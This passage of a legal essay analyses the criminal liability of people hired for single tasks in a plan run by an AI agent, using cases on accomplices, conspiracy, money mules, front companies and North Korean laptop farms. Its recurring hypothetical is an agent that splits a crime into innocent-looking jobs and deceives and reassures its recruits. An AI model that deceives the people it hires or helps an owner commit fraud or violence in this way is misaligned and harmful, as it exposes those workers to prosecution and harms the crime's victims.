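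The US Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014). Justus Rosemond took part in a marijuana sale that went wrong, and somebody on his side fired a gun. Prosecutors charged him with using a gun in a drug crime, and argued that if he hadn't fired it himself, he had helped the person who did. The Court held that a helper must know about the gun early enough to have a realistic chance of walking away. The jury instructions had not made this clear, so the Court sent the case back.

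Rosemond knew that he was committing one crime but may not have known about the more serious part of it. Splitting up the plan could put Ben in the same position, and it would then matter when he learns the rest. His transfer takes a few minutes, so a message revealing the fraud an hour later can't make him a party to it. Chloe's job lasts for months, so if she realises in the third week what the laptops are for and leaves them running, she is knowingly helping from then on.

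Justice Alito disagreed with the majority about a person who learns of the gun too late to leave safely but carries on. He argued that this person is still helping knowingly and should have to prove an excuse such as duress. The disagreement matters less for online work like Chloe's, because she can unplug the laptops at any time.

Knowing generally that some customers are criminals is different from knowing about a particular crime. Just Security describes how American prosecutors charged FedEx in 2014 with delivering drugs for illegal online pharmacies. According to the indictment, officials had warned the company several times, and it kept delivering even after courts had convicted some pharmacy operators. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. The judge had reportedly doubted they could prove that FedEx knew of the illegal drugs and intended their illegal distribution,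 and the company had given the pharmacies the same service as its other customers. Eli's position is much stronger, because even if he has read that more than a tenth of the jobs on a site are abusive, he has learned nothing about this envelope.

### Helping with a crime that never happens

Krook says that if the user abandons the plan, hired workers are immune from prosecution unless they encouraged him. He cites a 2006 report by the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales. But Parliament has since changed the law, and the Law Commission's *Assisting and Encouraging Crime/ Participating in Crime* says that the report's recommendations were reflected in Part 2 of the Serious Crime Act 2007. The Act created three offences for people who do something capable of encouraging or assisting a crime:

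| Section | What the person must intend or believe |
|---|---|
| 44 | He intends to encourage or assist an offence. It isn't enough that this was a foreseeable consequence of his act |
| 45 | He believes that someone will commit the offence and that his own act will encourage or assist it |
| 46 | He believes that someone will commit one or more of several offences, without knowing which, and that his own act will encourage or assist at least one of them |

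The crime itself doesn't have to take place, so a worker who knowingly rents a van for a robbery can be guilty even if the user abandons the plan. The maximum sentence is generally the same as for the crime the worker had in mind. He has a defence if he acted reasonably in the circumstances as he believed them to be.

Section 46 fits someone in Maxwell's position, and it could be useful against a contributor to an AI-directed plan who has worked out that the agent is planning either a fraud or a burglary for its owner and helps anyway. The Act lets prosecutors bring charges at an earlier stage of the plan, but it doesn't let them convict people who know less. Sections 45 and 46 both require a belief that someone will commit a crime, so Ben's one-in-five suspicion would not be enough, and Eli has no such belief.

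### One conspiracy or several

Under *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), a contributor who joins a federal conspiracy in the United States can be guilty of foreseeable crimes that other members commit to further it. A contributor's liability can therefore depend on whether several workers who each knew something of the plan belong to one conspiracy or to several. The Supreme Court reached different results in two cases on this question, both with opinions by Justice Wiley Rutledge.

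In *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), a broker named Simon Brown had arranged fraudulent loans under a federal housing program for a series of customers, most of whom had no connection with each other except through him. Prosecutors charged 32 people with a single conspiracy, but the evidence showed at least eight separate ones. The Court compared the arrangement to a wheel with spokes but no rim, and reversed the convictions. The customers may have done something wrong, but prosecutors had tried them together for a joint scheme that didn't exist, and jurors could easily have held one customer's fraud against another.

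In *Blumenthal v. United States* (1947), the Supreme Court held that a conspirator has to know the essential nature of the plan, but not every detail or every member. Salesmen had sold whiskey to tavern owners above the wartime price limit. They didn't know the whiskey's owner, and prosecutors never identified him. The Court still found a single conspiracy, because each salesman knew that his share came from a larger lot and that other people must be selling the rest.

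Workers who know only the AI agent resemble Brown's customers. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have each guessed that their own task is criminal. With the agent at the centre, they don't know about each other, and none of them cares whether the others do their jobs. They are harder to convict of conspiracy than Brown's customers, because each customer had at least made an agreement with Brown, and software probably can't be a party to an agreement. If Ben knows that there is a guilty owner and accepts the owner's offer through the agent, he and the owner may have a conspiracy, but it would not include Ana or Chloe.

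The way a plan divides its work can also connect the workers. Suppose the agent splits the $180,000 among twenty accounts and tells each account holder that he is handling one-twentieth of the total. If they all know the money is stolen, they are much closer to the whiskey salesmen, because each knows other people must be moving the rest. An agent that reassures its workers by explaining how their tasks fit together could make them easier to convict.

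A worker who knowingly helps with somebody else's crime can still be liable, because aiding a crime, unlike conspiracy, doesn't require an agreement. Hughes and Toulson say it is enough to be aware that someone is going to commit an offence and to assist it deliberately.

### A lie to the bank and a killing

Now suppose the owner wants people killed, and the $180,000 pays for an attack that kills three people. Ben knows nothing about this. The agent has told him that the trading firm is in a hurry and that banks ask tiresome questions, so when his bank calls, he lies and says he has sold a boat.

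In England he has probably committed fraud by false representation under section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006. Prosecutors would have to prove that he dishonestly said something he knew was or might be untrue, intending to gain by it, and his $9,000 fee would be the gain. It doesn't matter what the money was for or whether the bank lost anything. The maximum sentence is ten years. American prosecutors might try the federal bank fraud statute, which has a maximum of thirty years, but they would have to show that he used the lie to obtain money in the bank's custody.

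Ben isn't guilty of murder or manslaughter for the killings. In England, an accessory to murder must intend to help somebody kill or cause really serious injury, and Ben had no such intention. A helper can commit manslaughter by assisting an unlawful act if somebody then dies and all sober and reasonable people would have realised that the act carried a risk of some harm to another person, but nobody would expect a lie about a boat to injure anyone.

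Hughes and Toulson take the same approach to Ruddock, who was much closer to a death and whose appeal from Jamaica the judges heard alongside Jogee's. He had allegedly admitted to tying up a taxi driver during a robbery, but said that another man had cut the driver's throat. Even if Ruddock took part in the robbery, this did not automatically make him a party to the murder. Hughes and Toulson also give a milder example, in which someone encourages a friend to borrow a bicycle without permission. If the friend keeps it, he is guilty of theft, but the person who encouraged him is guilty only of the lesser offence of unauthorised taking.

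Ben's liability for the deaths changes with what he thinks the money is for, but his liability for the lie does not:

| What Ben thinks the money is for | The lie to the bank | The deaths |
|---|---|---|
| An impatient trading firm | Probably guilty of fraud | Not guilty |
| Something criminal, but he can't say what | Probably guilty of fraud | Probably not guilty, because he has no type of crime in mind |
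| Paying somebody to rough a man up | Probably guilty of fraud | Probably guilty of manslaughter |
| A deadly attack with either guns or a bomb | Probably guilty of fraud | Guilty of murder if he meant to help, as Maxwell did |

A legislature can also create offences between the lie and the killings. If the attack was terrorism, section 17 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 could apply. It covers a person who joins an arrangement to provide money when he has reasonable cause to suspect that the money may be used for terrorism. The UK Supreme Court held in *R v Lane and Letts* (2018) that he doesn't need to have actually suspected this if the facts he knew gave him reasonable cause to. Nothing Ben knew pointed to terrorism, so he should escape liability for this offence too, but a mule whose client had talked about an armed group might not.

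The deaths could still affect Ben's punishment for the fraud. When deciding how serious an offence is, an English judge must consider any harm it caused and any harm the offender intended or could have foreseen. Ben's lawyer would argue that the killers, not Ben's lie, caused the deaths. If the judge disagreed and gave him a much longer sentence, Ben would in effect be punished for deaths he could not have foreseen.

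Dividing up the plan has kept Ben from being guilty of murder, but not of fraud, because his own task included a deliberate lie. In Krook's hypothetical terrorist attack, an agent divides the work into five lawful errands, so a worker who does one without knowing its purpose has not committed even a lesser offence. The same is true of Dev and Eli. If a plan requires someone to get $180,000 past a bank, it is difficult to protect every worker in this way, because none of the tasks can be a crime in itself.

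## What money-mule cases show about proving knowledge

Police and prosecutors know Ben's job well. Money mules are probably the largest group of people who carry out a single step of a crime for organisers they have never met. Bank statements show what a mule did and almost exactly when, but it is much harder to prove what he thought he was doing. The authorities have had to decide how to treat thousands of people who may or may not have known they were helping to commit a crime.

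### The mule's step in a fraud

A fraudster abroad who persuades an American to send money still needs an American account to receive it. Victims are more willing to pay into a domestic account, and so are the state agencies that fraudsters cheat out of unemployment benefits, according to a 2021 article by two federal officials for the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). The money mule supplies the account and may also combine fifty payments of $1,000 into one $50,000 transfer that looks like ordinary business. When the police trace the money, they find the mule's name first.

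A money mule needs no special skill. According to *Money Mules*, a notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the organisers tell him which banks to visit, how many accounts to open and how much to withdraw each time.

The cover story gives the mule a reason to handle somebody else's money. It may be a remote job processing rebates or payments. *Public Service Alert Money Mules*, a notice from the inspector general of the FDIC, the American deposit insurer, describes such jobs as a common lure for job seekers. Ben's trading firm is one example. The story may also be a lottery prize that the winner can collect only after helping to move some money. Romance is perhaps the most effective story, because a person in love will accept many odd explanations. In an FBI example that CBS News reports, a fraudster posing as an Army captain overseas asked a man he had met online to help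 with the money for the captain's journey home. The man received $10,000, with instructions to withdraw it in small amounts and send it to a woman in Texas.

Many mules start as victims. The SCARS Institute, which runs a website for scam victims, recounts the case of Glenda Seim, who sent her pension and Social Security payments to a man she knew only through text messages. He then asked her to pawn electronic equipment that other people posted to her. Later she received wire transfers from strangers and deposited counterfeit cheques. Each request went only a little further than the one before, so it is hard to say when a reasonable person in her position would have seen that the romance was a fraud.

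### Unwitting, witting and complicit

The FBI sorts mules into three groups. As IC3 describes them, unwitting mules don't know they are part of a crime and generally believe they are helping a partner or an employer. Witting mules ignore warning signs or are willfully blind, and may keep opening accounts after bank staff have warned them. Complicit mules know their role, and some advertise their services, according to NAAG.

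A U.S. Department of Justice booklet lists signs that help tell the groups apart. Its description of unwitting mules includes keeping a portion of the money, so Ben's 5% fee would not by itself take him out of that group. Opening accounts at several banks in one's own name is a sign of a witting mule.

These labels are useful for deciding whom to investigate, but they don't match the mental states in criminal law. The witting group is the hardest to match because it includes people who meet the *Global-Tech* test for willful blindness, people who noticed something odd and carried on, who may be only reckless, and perhaps people who should have noticed and didn't. The usual American laundering charge requires knowledge that the money came from some form of crime, though not which crime, so many witting mules may not be guilty of it.

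The same FBI notice warns that mules face prison, a fine or community service "even if unwitting". This is misleading as a statement of American law, because the federal charges for fraud and laundering require intent or knowledge, and a truly unwitting mule has neither. The warning would be more accurate in Singapore, where negligence can be enough for a conviction.

Mules also move between groups. NAAG describes mules who begin innocently and then hear increasingly improbable explanations, receive unemployment cheques from several states, or learn from their bank that it has closed their account for fraud. A prosecutor therefore has to show when the mule understood what he was doing and that he moved money afterwards.

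### A letter instead of a charge

American agencies run an annual campaign against mules, the Money Mule Initiative, and most of the people it reaches get a letter. CBS News reports that the FBI sternly warns mules it considers unwitting, and that they generally avoid prosecution. If a letter seems too mild, the government can ask a civil court to order the person to stop. It reserves criminal charges for people it believes acted knowingly.

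NAAG gives the figures for 2020. The later figures come from two U.S. Department of Justice announcements: *U.S. Law Enforcement Disrupts Networks Used to Transfer Fraud Proceeds*, on the fifth campaign, and *U.S. Law Enforcement Takes Action Against More Than 3,000 Money Mules*, on the campaign that ended in 2024.

| Campaign | Warning letters | Civil or administrative actions | People facing criminal charges |
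|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | More than 2,000 | 32 | More than 35, including arrests |
| Fifth | More than 4,000 | 12 | More than 25 |
| 2024 | About 2,970 | No figure given | More than 20 |

In the two later campaigns, the agencies sent roughly 150 letters for every person charged. The share of mules who are guilty could be higher than that ratio suggests, because a letter costs almost nothing, while proving knowledge beyond reasonable doubt takes months, and NAAG says there are far more mules than the authorities have the resources to pursue. Prosecutors also charge mules outside the campaigns. RTTNews' *Justice Department Announces Largest-Ever Crackdown On Scammers* (2026) gives a newer total of more than 400 cases against over 800 defendants since March, but it doesn't count mules separately.

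Singapore responded to a similar imbalance by making carelessness a crime. The American letter is meant to address the same problem without changing the mental state the offence requires.

Most letters tell the mule that the authorities believe he is helping a fraud, explain how that kind of fraud works, set out what could happen if he continues, and include a line for his signature. An investigator keeps a signed copy, and may first read the letter aloud and answer questions. According to NAAG, a phone interview and a mailed letter often work as well as a visit.

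The letter gives a person who really didn't know a chance to stop before he gets into worse trouble. It also creates evidence. Before Ben signs it, he can say that he never suspected fraud, and a prosecutor may be unable to prove otherwise. If he forwards another payment a week later, he can no longer say that nobody told him, and the prosecutor can count the transfers he made after signing. Some letters add that merely switching to a different way of sending money may look like an attempt to hide. NAAG notes that when a mule has been warned before, evidence of criminal intent may already exist. The police warning to Christina Cheong in Singapore had a similar effect, although prosecutors there did not need to rely on it as much.

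A mule who disobeys a civil order can be in contempt of court. The main question then is whether he knew about the order and broke it, which is far easier to prove than what he believed about a stranger's money.

But a signed letter proves only that he was told, not that he believed it. Fraudsters get back in touch with their mules and assure them that the agent was mistaken, and people in a romance scam may trust a partner of two years over an investigator they met once. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people receive letters, of whom 900 had no idea and 100 had known all along. If 5% of the innocent recipients continue because the fraudster persuades them, and half of the guilty ones continue because it pays, then 45 of the 95 people who continue are still deceived, and convicting all 95 would be wrong in nearly half the cases.

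The real proportions may be much better. NAAG reports that the vast majority of people who receive letters stop, but the agencies check this mainly through banks' reports of suspicious activity, which could miss somebody who has switched to cash. Some mules may also continue out of fear, since IC3 warns that criminals may threaten a mule or his family with violence if he tries to leave. A mule who continues for that reason knows the truth but may have a defence of duress.

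### What has persuaded courts

Many mules who do face charges plead guilty, so the evidence is never tested at trial. Training slides from the National Adult Protective Services Association (NAPSA, 2020) describe *United States v. Joshi*, a Texas case with over 15,000 known victims and $300 million in losses. All 24 "money runners" charged in the case pleaded guilty to conspiracy and received sentences ranging from probation to 20 years.

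The slides also list the kinds of evidence that investigators collect against runners: WhatsApp chats with organisers in India, hotel bills, discarded prepaid cards, GPS records of their travel, and supermarket video that led to their number plates. Most of this shows where a runner went and what he did there, but the chats can show what he asked, what he was told and what seemed to worry him. GPS records help prove knowledge only indirectly, by showing a pattern of travel that no honest errand would explain.

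Bashiru Ganiyu did go to trial. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Annual Report to Congress on Department of Justice Activities* (2025), more than 40 victims, many of them older people in supposed online romances, sent money to ten bank accounts in the name of his purported business in the Bronx. At the direction of other members of the group, he passed the money on to them or sent it abroad. In April 2024 a jury convicted him of conspiring to commit fraud, to launder money and to receive stolen money. The court sentenced him to 13 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit more than $11.7 million.

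At least four of the victims testified. Their testimony about their false partners could prove the fraud, but not what Ganiyu knew. The bank accounts were presumably the strongest evidence of that. One unexpected payment from a stranger might have an innocent explanation, but nearly $12 million from dozens of people with no evident connection to the business is very hard to explain innocently.

Couriers who meet the victims usually see more of the crime than a mule who sees only his bank balance. The same report describes a Texas scheme in which scammers told older people to hand their savings, in cash or gold, to a "government agent". Three couriers pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, and two of them had been sentenced to 97 and 63 months by the time of the report. In a New Jersey case from the 2024 campaign, prosecutors alleged that couriers often gave false names and handed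 victims fake receipts. If prosecutors can prove this, they need little other evidence of knowledge, because a person who thinks he is running an honest errand has no reason to invent a name.

Other evidence is easier to explain away:

| Evidence | Why it suggests knowledge | What an innocent mule could answer |
|---|---|---|
| A lie to the bank | He expected the truth to stop the transfer | The organiser told him banks were obstructive and gave him the words |
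| Accounts closed for fraud | The bank had no reason to deceive him | The organiser said it was a mistake and he believed it |
| An account in a business name | The business hid where the money came from | He thought he and his online partner were starting a real company |
| A large commission | Nobody pays that much for a few minutes' honest work | He had never done such work and didn't know what it paid |
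| Messages | They record his doubts | He was joking, or the reply satisfied him |
| A signed warning | He knew what the police thought | He trusted the organiser more |

Ben's lie to the bank about the boat doesn't prove that he had stopped believing in the trading firm, even though it looks like the strongest piece of evidence, because fraudsters can script such lies for their victims. American investigators once found a chat in which one fraudster drafted a lie for another to pass on to a woman who was herself a fraud victim. She was to tell her bank that a stranger was her business associate and that everything was fine, because the real reason had to stay confidential.

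These items of evidence are more convincing together. A mule can say that one bank closed his account by mistake, but that explanation is harder to believe after four banks have done so. Asking questions doesn't always help him either. The Justice Department's report mentions two people convicted over fraudulent prize notices who said that lawyers had approved their mailings. A federal appeals court upheld the convictions because the jury could reasonably have found that they sought the advice in bad faith, to prepare a defence. They were not mules, but a court could treat reassurances that a mule had carefully saved in the same way if the other evidence suggested that he knew about the crime.

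Prosecutors can also lose by choosing the wrong charge, as the reversal of Roberto Macias's drug conspiracy conviction shows. For most mules, a charge that requires proving what the mule knew about the money is much safer for the prosecutor than one that requires proving knowledge of the whole scheme.

### When suspicion is enough

Under British law, prosecutors can prove suspicion instead of knowledge. Section 328 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes it an offence to join an arrangement that one knows or suspects helps someone else keep or control criminal property. The maximum sentence is 14 years. The leading decision on the meaning of "suspects" is the Court of Appeal's *R v Da Silva* (2006), which concerned an earlier version of the offence.

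Hilda Da Silva's husband managed the coffee bars at King's Cross station in London and submitted the staff's time sheets. On ten occasions between 2001 and 2003, the company paid wages for three "ghost workers", people who were not working there, into one of her two bank accounts. Her defence was that her husband had told her his area manager wanted a bank account for staff who couldn't open their own. That explanation is very close to the one about the trading firm waiting for its account to open.

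The jury acquitted her of obtaining the money by deception together with her husband. It convicted her of the lesser charges, which required only that she knew or suspected that he was or had been engaged in crime, or had benefited from it. The judge had told the jurors that if they thought she knew, they would convict her on the deception charges, so they almost certainly convicted her of the lesser charges because suspicion was enough.

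The judge had also said that any "inkling or fleeting thought" would be enough. The Court of Appeal thought this went too far. A defendant must think there is a possibility, "more than fanciful", that the relevant facts exist, and a vague feeling of unease is not enough. But the suspicion doesn't have to be clear or firmly grounded, and the prosecutor doesn't have to show reasonable grounds for it. The court upheld the convictions anyway. Da Silva had said nothing to the police about the payments and did not testify, and the only evidence for the cover story came from her husband, whom the jury had disbelieved.

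The British test applies much earlier than the one in *Global-Tech*. Suppose that 1 in 100 jobs like Ben's is criminal, and that banks close the account 20 times as often when the job is criminal as when it is honest. After one closure, the odds of crime rise from 1:99 to 20:99, or about 17%. After a second, treated as independent of the first, they rise to 400:99, or about 80%. If Ben draws these conclusions himself, then in Britain he is probably guilty of any transfer he makes after the first closure, because 17% is surely more than fanciful. Under *Global-Tech*, he doesn't believe in a high probability of crime until the second closure, and he must also take deliberate steps to avoid the truth. Courts give no such figures, and few mules calculate odds.

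The test still depends on what the defendant actually thought. A person who believes the whole story and never suspects anything is innocent, however foolish he was. Eli's envelope would make him vaguely uneasy at most. The Court of Appeal also allowed for somebody who has a real suspicion and then honestly dismisses it, in which case the judge might have to direct the jury that the suspicion must be settled. This could matter a good deal if an AI agent answers every doubt within seconds. If the agent's false contract reassures Ben, he may be innocent in Britain too, although jurors could well disagree about whether he dismissed his suspicion honestly.

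Suspicion is enough for some British charges, but not for conspiracy to launder money. Law Gazette's *Money laundering* notes that under *R v Saik*, a 2006 House of Lords decision, a defendant charged with conspiracy must know that the property is criminal or, if it has not yet been identified, intend that it will be. American prosecutors mostly charge mules with conspiracy, but a British prosecutor who did the same could not rely on suspicion alone.

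A British mule can also protect himself from liability under section 328 by reporting his suspicion and waiting for official consent before he moves the money. A threshold as low as *Da Silva*'s would be much harsher without this option.

### What mules say, and who ends up in court

Police interviews like those in Singapore, where most mules claimed ignorance, can't show how many were lying. The American categories have the same weakness, because agents decide who is unwitting partly from the mules' own accounts.

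Guilty pleas, by contrast, can overstate what a mule knew. A mule facing a possible 20 years may admit knowledge in return for a lighter sentence, even if he was unsure at the time. So the 24 pleas in *Joshi* are good evidence that prosecutors had a strong case, but weaker evidence of what each runner believed on his first trip.

Prosecutors also choose whom to charge from thousands of candidates. They pick the ones with false names, business accounts and incriminating messages, so a high conviction rate among those defendants is very weak evidence about the typical mule, who got a letter. The trials alone would give the impression that mules nearly always know, and the letters alone would give the opposite impression.

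### From forty transfers to one errand

If Ben kept working for the agent, he would come to closely resemble the mules in these cases. His bank would ask questions, perhaps close his account, and report him to the authorities, and an investigator might contact him. By the tenth transfer, he would have guessed that something was wrong unless he were unusually trusting or incurious.

After a single transfer, most of this evidence doesn't exist yet, because no bank has closed an account and no warning letter has arrived. A prosecutor has only the job's fee, hurry and secrecy, and whatever Ben wrote to the agent. That might be enough to prove suspicion in Britain, but it would be a much weaker case for knowledge in the United States unless the messages were damaging. If an agent hired a new person for every payment, each case would stay at this early stage, and a warning letter would reach each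 person only after they had finished.

The evidence against mules also depends on institutions that watch them. Banks look for odd payments, must report them, and sometimes tell the customer what is wrong. Nobody monitors office photography this way, so if Dev photographed reception areas every week for a year, nobody would close his account or send him a letter, and he would learn little. Repeating a task makes a worker suspicious only if something about it reveals the crime or somebody tells him. A hiring platform could do part of what banks do by telling workers when it has removed a client for fraud. A worker who then accepted another job from that client would be in much the same position as a mule who had signed a letter.

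Mules have also been useful because they can lead the police to whoever recruited them, but this may not carry over to AI-directed plans. In a Missouri case from the 2024 campaign, prosecutors charged a man who had allegedly recruited college students as couriers, and two others who had allegedly given the students their assignments. The announcement mentions no charges against the students. If an AI agent recruits the mules and gives them their assignments, a cooperative mule can offer the police only a chat history and an account name.

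## What cases of front companies, laptop hosts and deceived couriers show

Real cases have also involved people like Ana, Chloe and Eli. Some lent their names to companies that moved weapons. Others kept laptops running for North Korean programmers or drove drugs across borders. Two women smeared nerve agent on a man's face and said they had thought it was a prank. No bank had questioned most of these people, so prosecutors needed other evidence of what they knew.

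### Lending a name to a company

Lu Zhang was a director of SP Trading, a New Zealand company, in much the same sense that Ana is a director of hers. SP Trading was a front company, a company whose apparent business hides who controls it or what it does. In December 2009, Thai authorities in Bangkok searched a cargo plane that SP Trading had chartered and found about 35 tonnes of weapons from North Korea. Zhang, who reportedly worked at a Burger King, had become a director through a firm that set up companies for foreign clients. A New Zealand court later convicted her of giving false addresses on company documents, but not of any offence related to the weapons.

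The court could punish her because her own small task included a false statement, much as Ben could be guilty of lying to his bank without being guilty of what the money paid for. Ana's risk therefore depends partly on whether the forms she signed were accurate. If they were, prosecutors would have to prove that she knew something about the fraud.

In the United States, prosecutors would have to prove even more if Ana's company had broken sanctions. Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, under which a violation is a crime only if it is willful. The Export Control Reform Act, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses, has the same requirement, and the maximum sentence under both is 20 years. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about selling guns without a licence, the Supreme Court held that a person acts willfully if he knows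 that his conduct is unlawful, even if he can't say which law it breaks. Courts have generally read the sanctions laws the same way.

Ignorance of the law, which is normally no defence, can therefore be one here. Suppose Ana's company buys machine parts and ships them to Iran. If she thinks they are going to Dubai, she isn't guilty, because she doesn't know the relevant fact. If she knows they are going to Iran but has never heard of sanctions and sees nothing wrong with the sale, she still isn't guilty. She is guilty if she knows where they are going and knows that the sale is illegal, even if she can't say which law it breaks.

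Prosecutors usually prove willfulness by pointing to concealment, such as a false destination or an invented customer, because somebody who thinks a shipment is lawful has little reason to hide it. But concealment is evidence only against people who took part in it or knew about it, and the people running a front company may hide as much from its nominee director as from customs.

A defendant's concealment doesn't always prove that he knew about the law he broke. In 2009 the Seventh Circuit reversed the conviction of Doli Pulungan, who had tried to send 100 riflescopes to Indonesia without a licence and had been secretive about where they were going. He seems to have believed, wrongly, that the United States still had an arms embargo on Indonesia, which could explain his secrecy. The court found too little evidence that he knew the scopes needed a licence. That standard is stricter than the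 one in *Bryan*, and the case concerned a separate statute on weapons exports.

Mehmet Hakan Atilla was also convicted after disputing what he knew. He was a deputy general manager of Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank that held money from Iranian oil sales. A gold trader named Reza Zarrab used front companies and false paperwork to move this money, some of it through American banks. Zarrab pleaded guilty and testified against Atilla at a trial in New York. Former US Treasury officials testified about meetings where they had discussed US sanctions on Iran with the bank. Atilla told the jury that he had not joined the scheme. In January 2018 the jury convicted him on five counts, including conspiracy to violate the sanctions, and acquitted him of money laundering. The judge, who regarded him as a subordinate doing what his boss wanted, sentenced him to 32 months, far less than prosecutors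 had asked for.

Atilla was a senior banker, officials had explained the rules to him, and Zarrab, the organiser, could testify about his conversations with Atilla. Ana has no such expertise, and nobody has explained the rules to her. If her only contact was an AI agent, prosecutors would have to rely on its messages instead of testimony like Zarrab's.

### Christina Chapman's laptops

American prosecutors are now familiar with jobs like Chloe's. North Korea has thousands of programmers who get remote jobs at foreign companies under other people's names, and its government takes an estimated 85–90% of their pay, according to Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026). An American employer mails its new recruit a laptop and expects it to stay in the United States, so a paid host receives the laptop at home, installs software that lets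 someone abroad control it, and leaves it switched on.

The best-known host is Christina Chapman of Arizona. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) describes how she helped North Koreans use 68 stolen identities to get jobs at 309 American companies. Two international businesses were also victims, and the scheme brought in more than $17 million. Chapman pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit wire fraud, conspiring to launder money, and aggravated identity theft. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison.

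Her involvement seems to have begun with a fairly ordinary approach in 2020, when, according to court filings, a stranger contacted her on LinkedIn and asked her to be the American face of a company. Her later actions are much harder to explain innocently. When investigators searched her house in October 2023, they took more than 90 laptops, which she had organised with notes showing the employer and supposed employee for each. She had sent 49 laptops and other devices abroad, several of them to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. She also forged payroll cheques in the names of the stolen identities. The filings quote a message in which she worried about going to federal prison for falsifying documents.

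A host with one laptop can believe it belongs to the person whose name is on the parcel. Chapman had dozens and had to keep track of which false employee used which machine, so she couldn't do the job properly without understanding the deception. Her pay alone would not have revealed much. According to Fortune (2025), she charged the North Koreans $176,850, only about 1% of what the scheme brought in, while Ben's fee was 5%.

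None of her three offences is a sanctions offence, so prosecutors didn't need to prove that she had heard of sanctions or knew the workers were North Korean, as long as she knew they were deceiving the employers. Aggravated identity theft also requires knowing that the identity belonged to a real person, as the Supreme Court held in *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009). A host who thought the name on a laptop was invented could be guilty of the fraud but not of aggravated identity theft.

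### The hosts of 2026

Sentences since Chapman's have varied widely. The first two cases in the table come from the US Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, the next two from its *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*, and the last from its *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme*.

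| Defendant | What he did | His payment | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kejia Wang | Managed the American side, supervised at least five hosts and set up shell companies | A share of nearly $700,000 | 108 months |
| Zhenxing Wang | Hosted laptops and set up shell companies | A share of the same sum | 92 months |
| Erick Prince | Hosted laptops, and used his own company to supply workers he knew were abroad and using false identities | $89,000 | 18 months |
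| Matthew Knoot | Hosted laptops addressed to "Andrew M.", then lied to investigators and destroyed evidence | $15,100 | 18 months |
| Alexander Travis | Lent his own identity and hosted laptops while serving in the US Army | At least $51,397 | 12 months |

The two Wangs' case is the closest to a front-company case. Their firms, such as Hopana Tech, had no employees and no business. They existed to make the programmers look like staff of real American companies and to collect their pay. Kejia Wang went to China twice to meet people involved in the scheme, including an old classmate he knew was North Korean. Somebody who creates a sham company knows that it is a sham, but Ana registered hers for an investor who, as far as she could tell, might have been planning a real business.

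Travis and two other men, Jason Salazar and Audricus Phagnasay, let the programmers apply for jobs in their names with false CVs. The programmers then used the men's identities to get through video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting. The court ordered Salazar, who earned at least $4,500, to forfeit $409,876, and Phagnasay, who earned at least $3,450, to forfeit $681,926. The announcement gives a prison term only for Travis.

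These three might have believed that the programmer was Chinese or Ukrainian, but they knew the essential fact that an employer thought it was hiring them and somebody else would do the work. No cover story could have hidden that from them. An AI agent would have the same difficulty if it needed somebody to interview for a job he wasn't going to do.

Hosts who only plug in a laptop may know less. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, reports that the organisers offer low-income Americans small freelance jobs. The organisers usually claim to be from China or elsewhere in East Asia and to need a temporary presence in the United States, or to be Eastern Europeans who have fled the war in Ukraine. Either story gives a sympathetic reason for wanting an American address, but explains less well why an employer must not know where its employee is.

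Adam Meyers of the security firm CrowdStrike told Volz, in *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream*, that hosts get "kind of hooked on it initially" and then the organisers want more from them. A host may start out innocent and become guilty as more laptops arrive. The FBI has also warned of threats of violence in these schemes, so some hosts may continue out of fear.

In September 2026 the FBI searched more than 40 homes in Texas and took 187 laptops and other devices. That is fewer than five per home, compared with more than 90 laptops at Chapman's. Agents arrested none of the hosts but warned them that they could face criminal penalties if they continued. Like the warning letters to money mules, these warnings will make it harder for a host to claim ignorance later. The lack of arrests doesn't show that the hosts were innocent, because a senior FBI official said that the FBI chose not to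 make arrests partly to move quickly instead of waiting for prosecutors to prepare charges.

The Justice Department says in its announcements that these schemes use "witting and unwitting" helpers, but nobody has published an estimate of how many are in each group. The criminal cases can't provide one, for the same reasons that mule prosecutions can't. Emanuel Ashtor, indicted with Prince, was still awaiting trial in May 2026, so a jury may yet have to decide what a defendant in one of these schemes knew.

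In its October advisory, the FBI lists paid tasks such as shipping packages, appearing on camera and giving a urine sample for somebody else's drug test, and warns that "these actions are illegal". This is too broad, because shipping a package is not a crime in itself and the person who does it may not know of any deception. Someone who gives a urine sample under another person's name, however, knows that he is deceiving somebody.

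The deceived employers also helped the schemes by sending out the laptops, opening their networks and paying the wages that the schemes depended on. Prosecutors reasonably treat them as victims. But the employers had interviewed these workers and often checked their documents, and many were large corporations with security departments. If hundreds of them could miss the deception, a host with one laptop might have missed it too. The employers are also an awkward example for supporters of strict liability. The US government can impose civil fines for breaking sanctions without proving a guilty mental state, so a company that unknowingly paid a North Korean could in principle be fined.

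### Whether most couriers know

Delilah Diaz drove into the United States from Mexico in August 2020 with just over 54 pounds of methamphetamine hidden in her car. According to the US Supreme Court's *Diaz v. United States* (2024), she told officers that the car belonged to her boyfriend and that she did not know about the drugs. But she had met him two or three times at most and knew neither his address nor his phone number. She also had two phones, one of which she could not unlock and said came from a friend she would rather not name.

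The offence required Diaz to know that she was carrying drugs. At her trial an experienced federal agent, Andrew Flood, testified as an expert that "in most circumstances" drivers like her do know. He said that an organisation using an ignorant driver couldn't be sure where its drugs would end up, and would then have to get them out of the car without the driver noticing. Diaz's drugs were worth an estimated $368,550 at retail. Flood had not been involved in her case, and he accepted that traffickers sometimes use people who don't know. The jury convicted her, and the judge sentenced her to 84 months.

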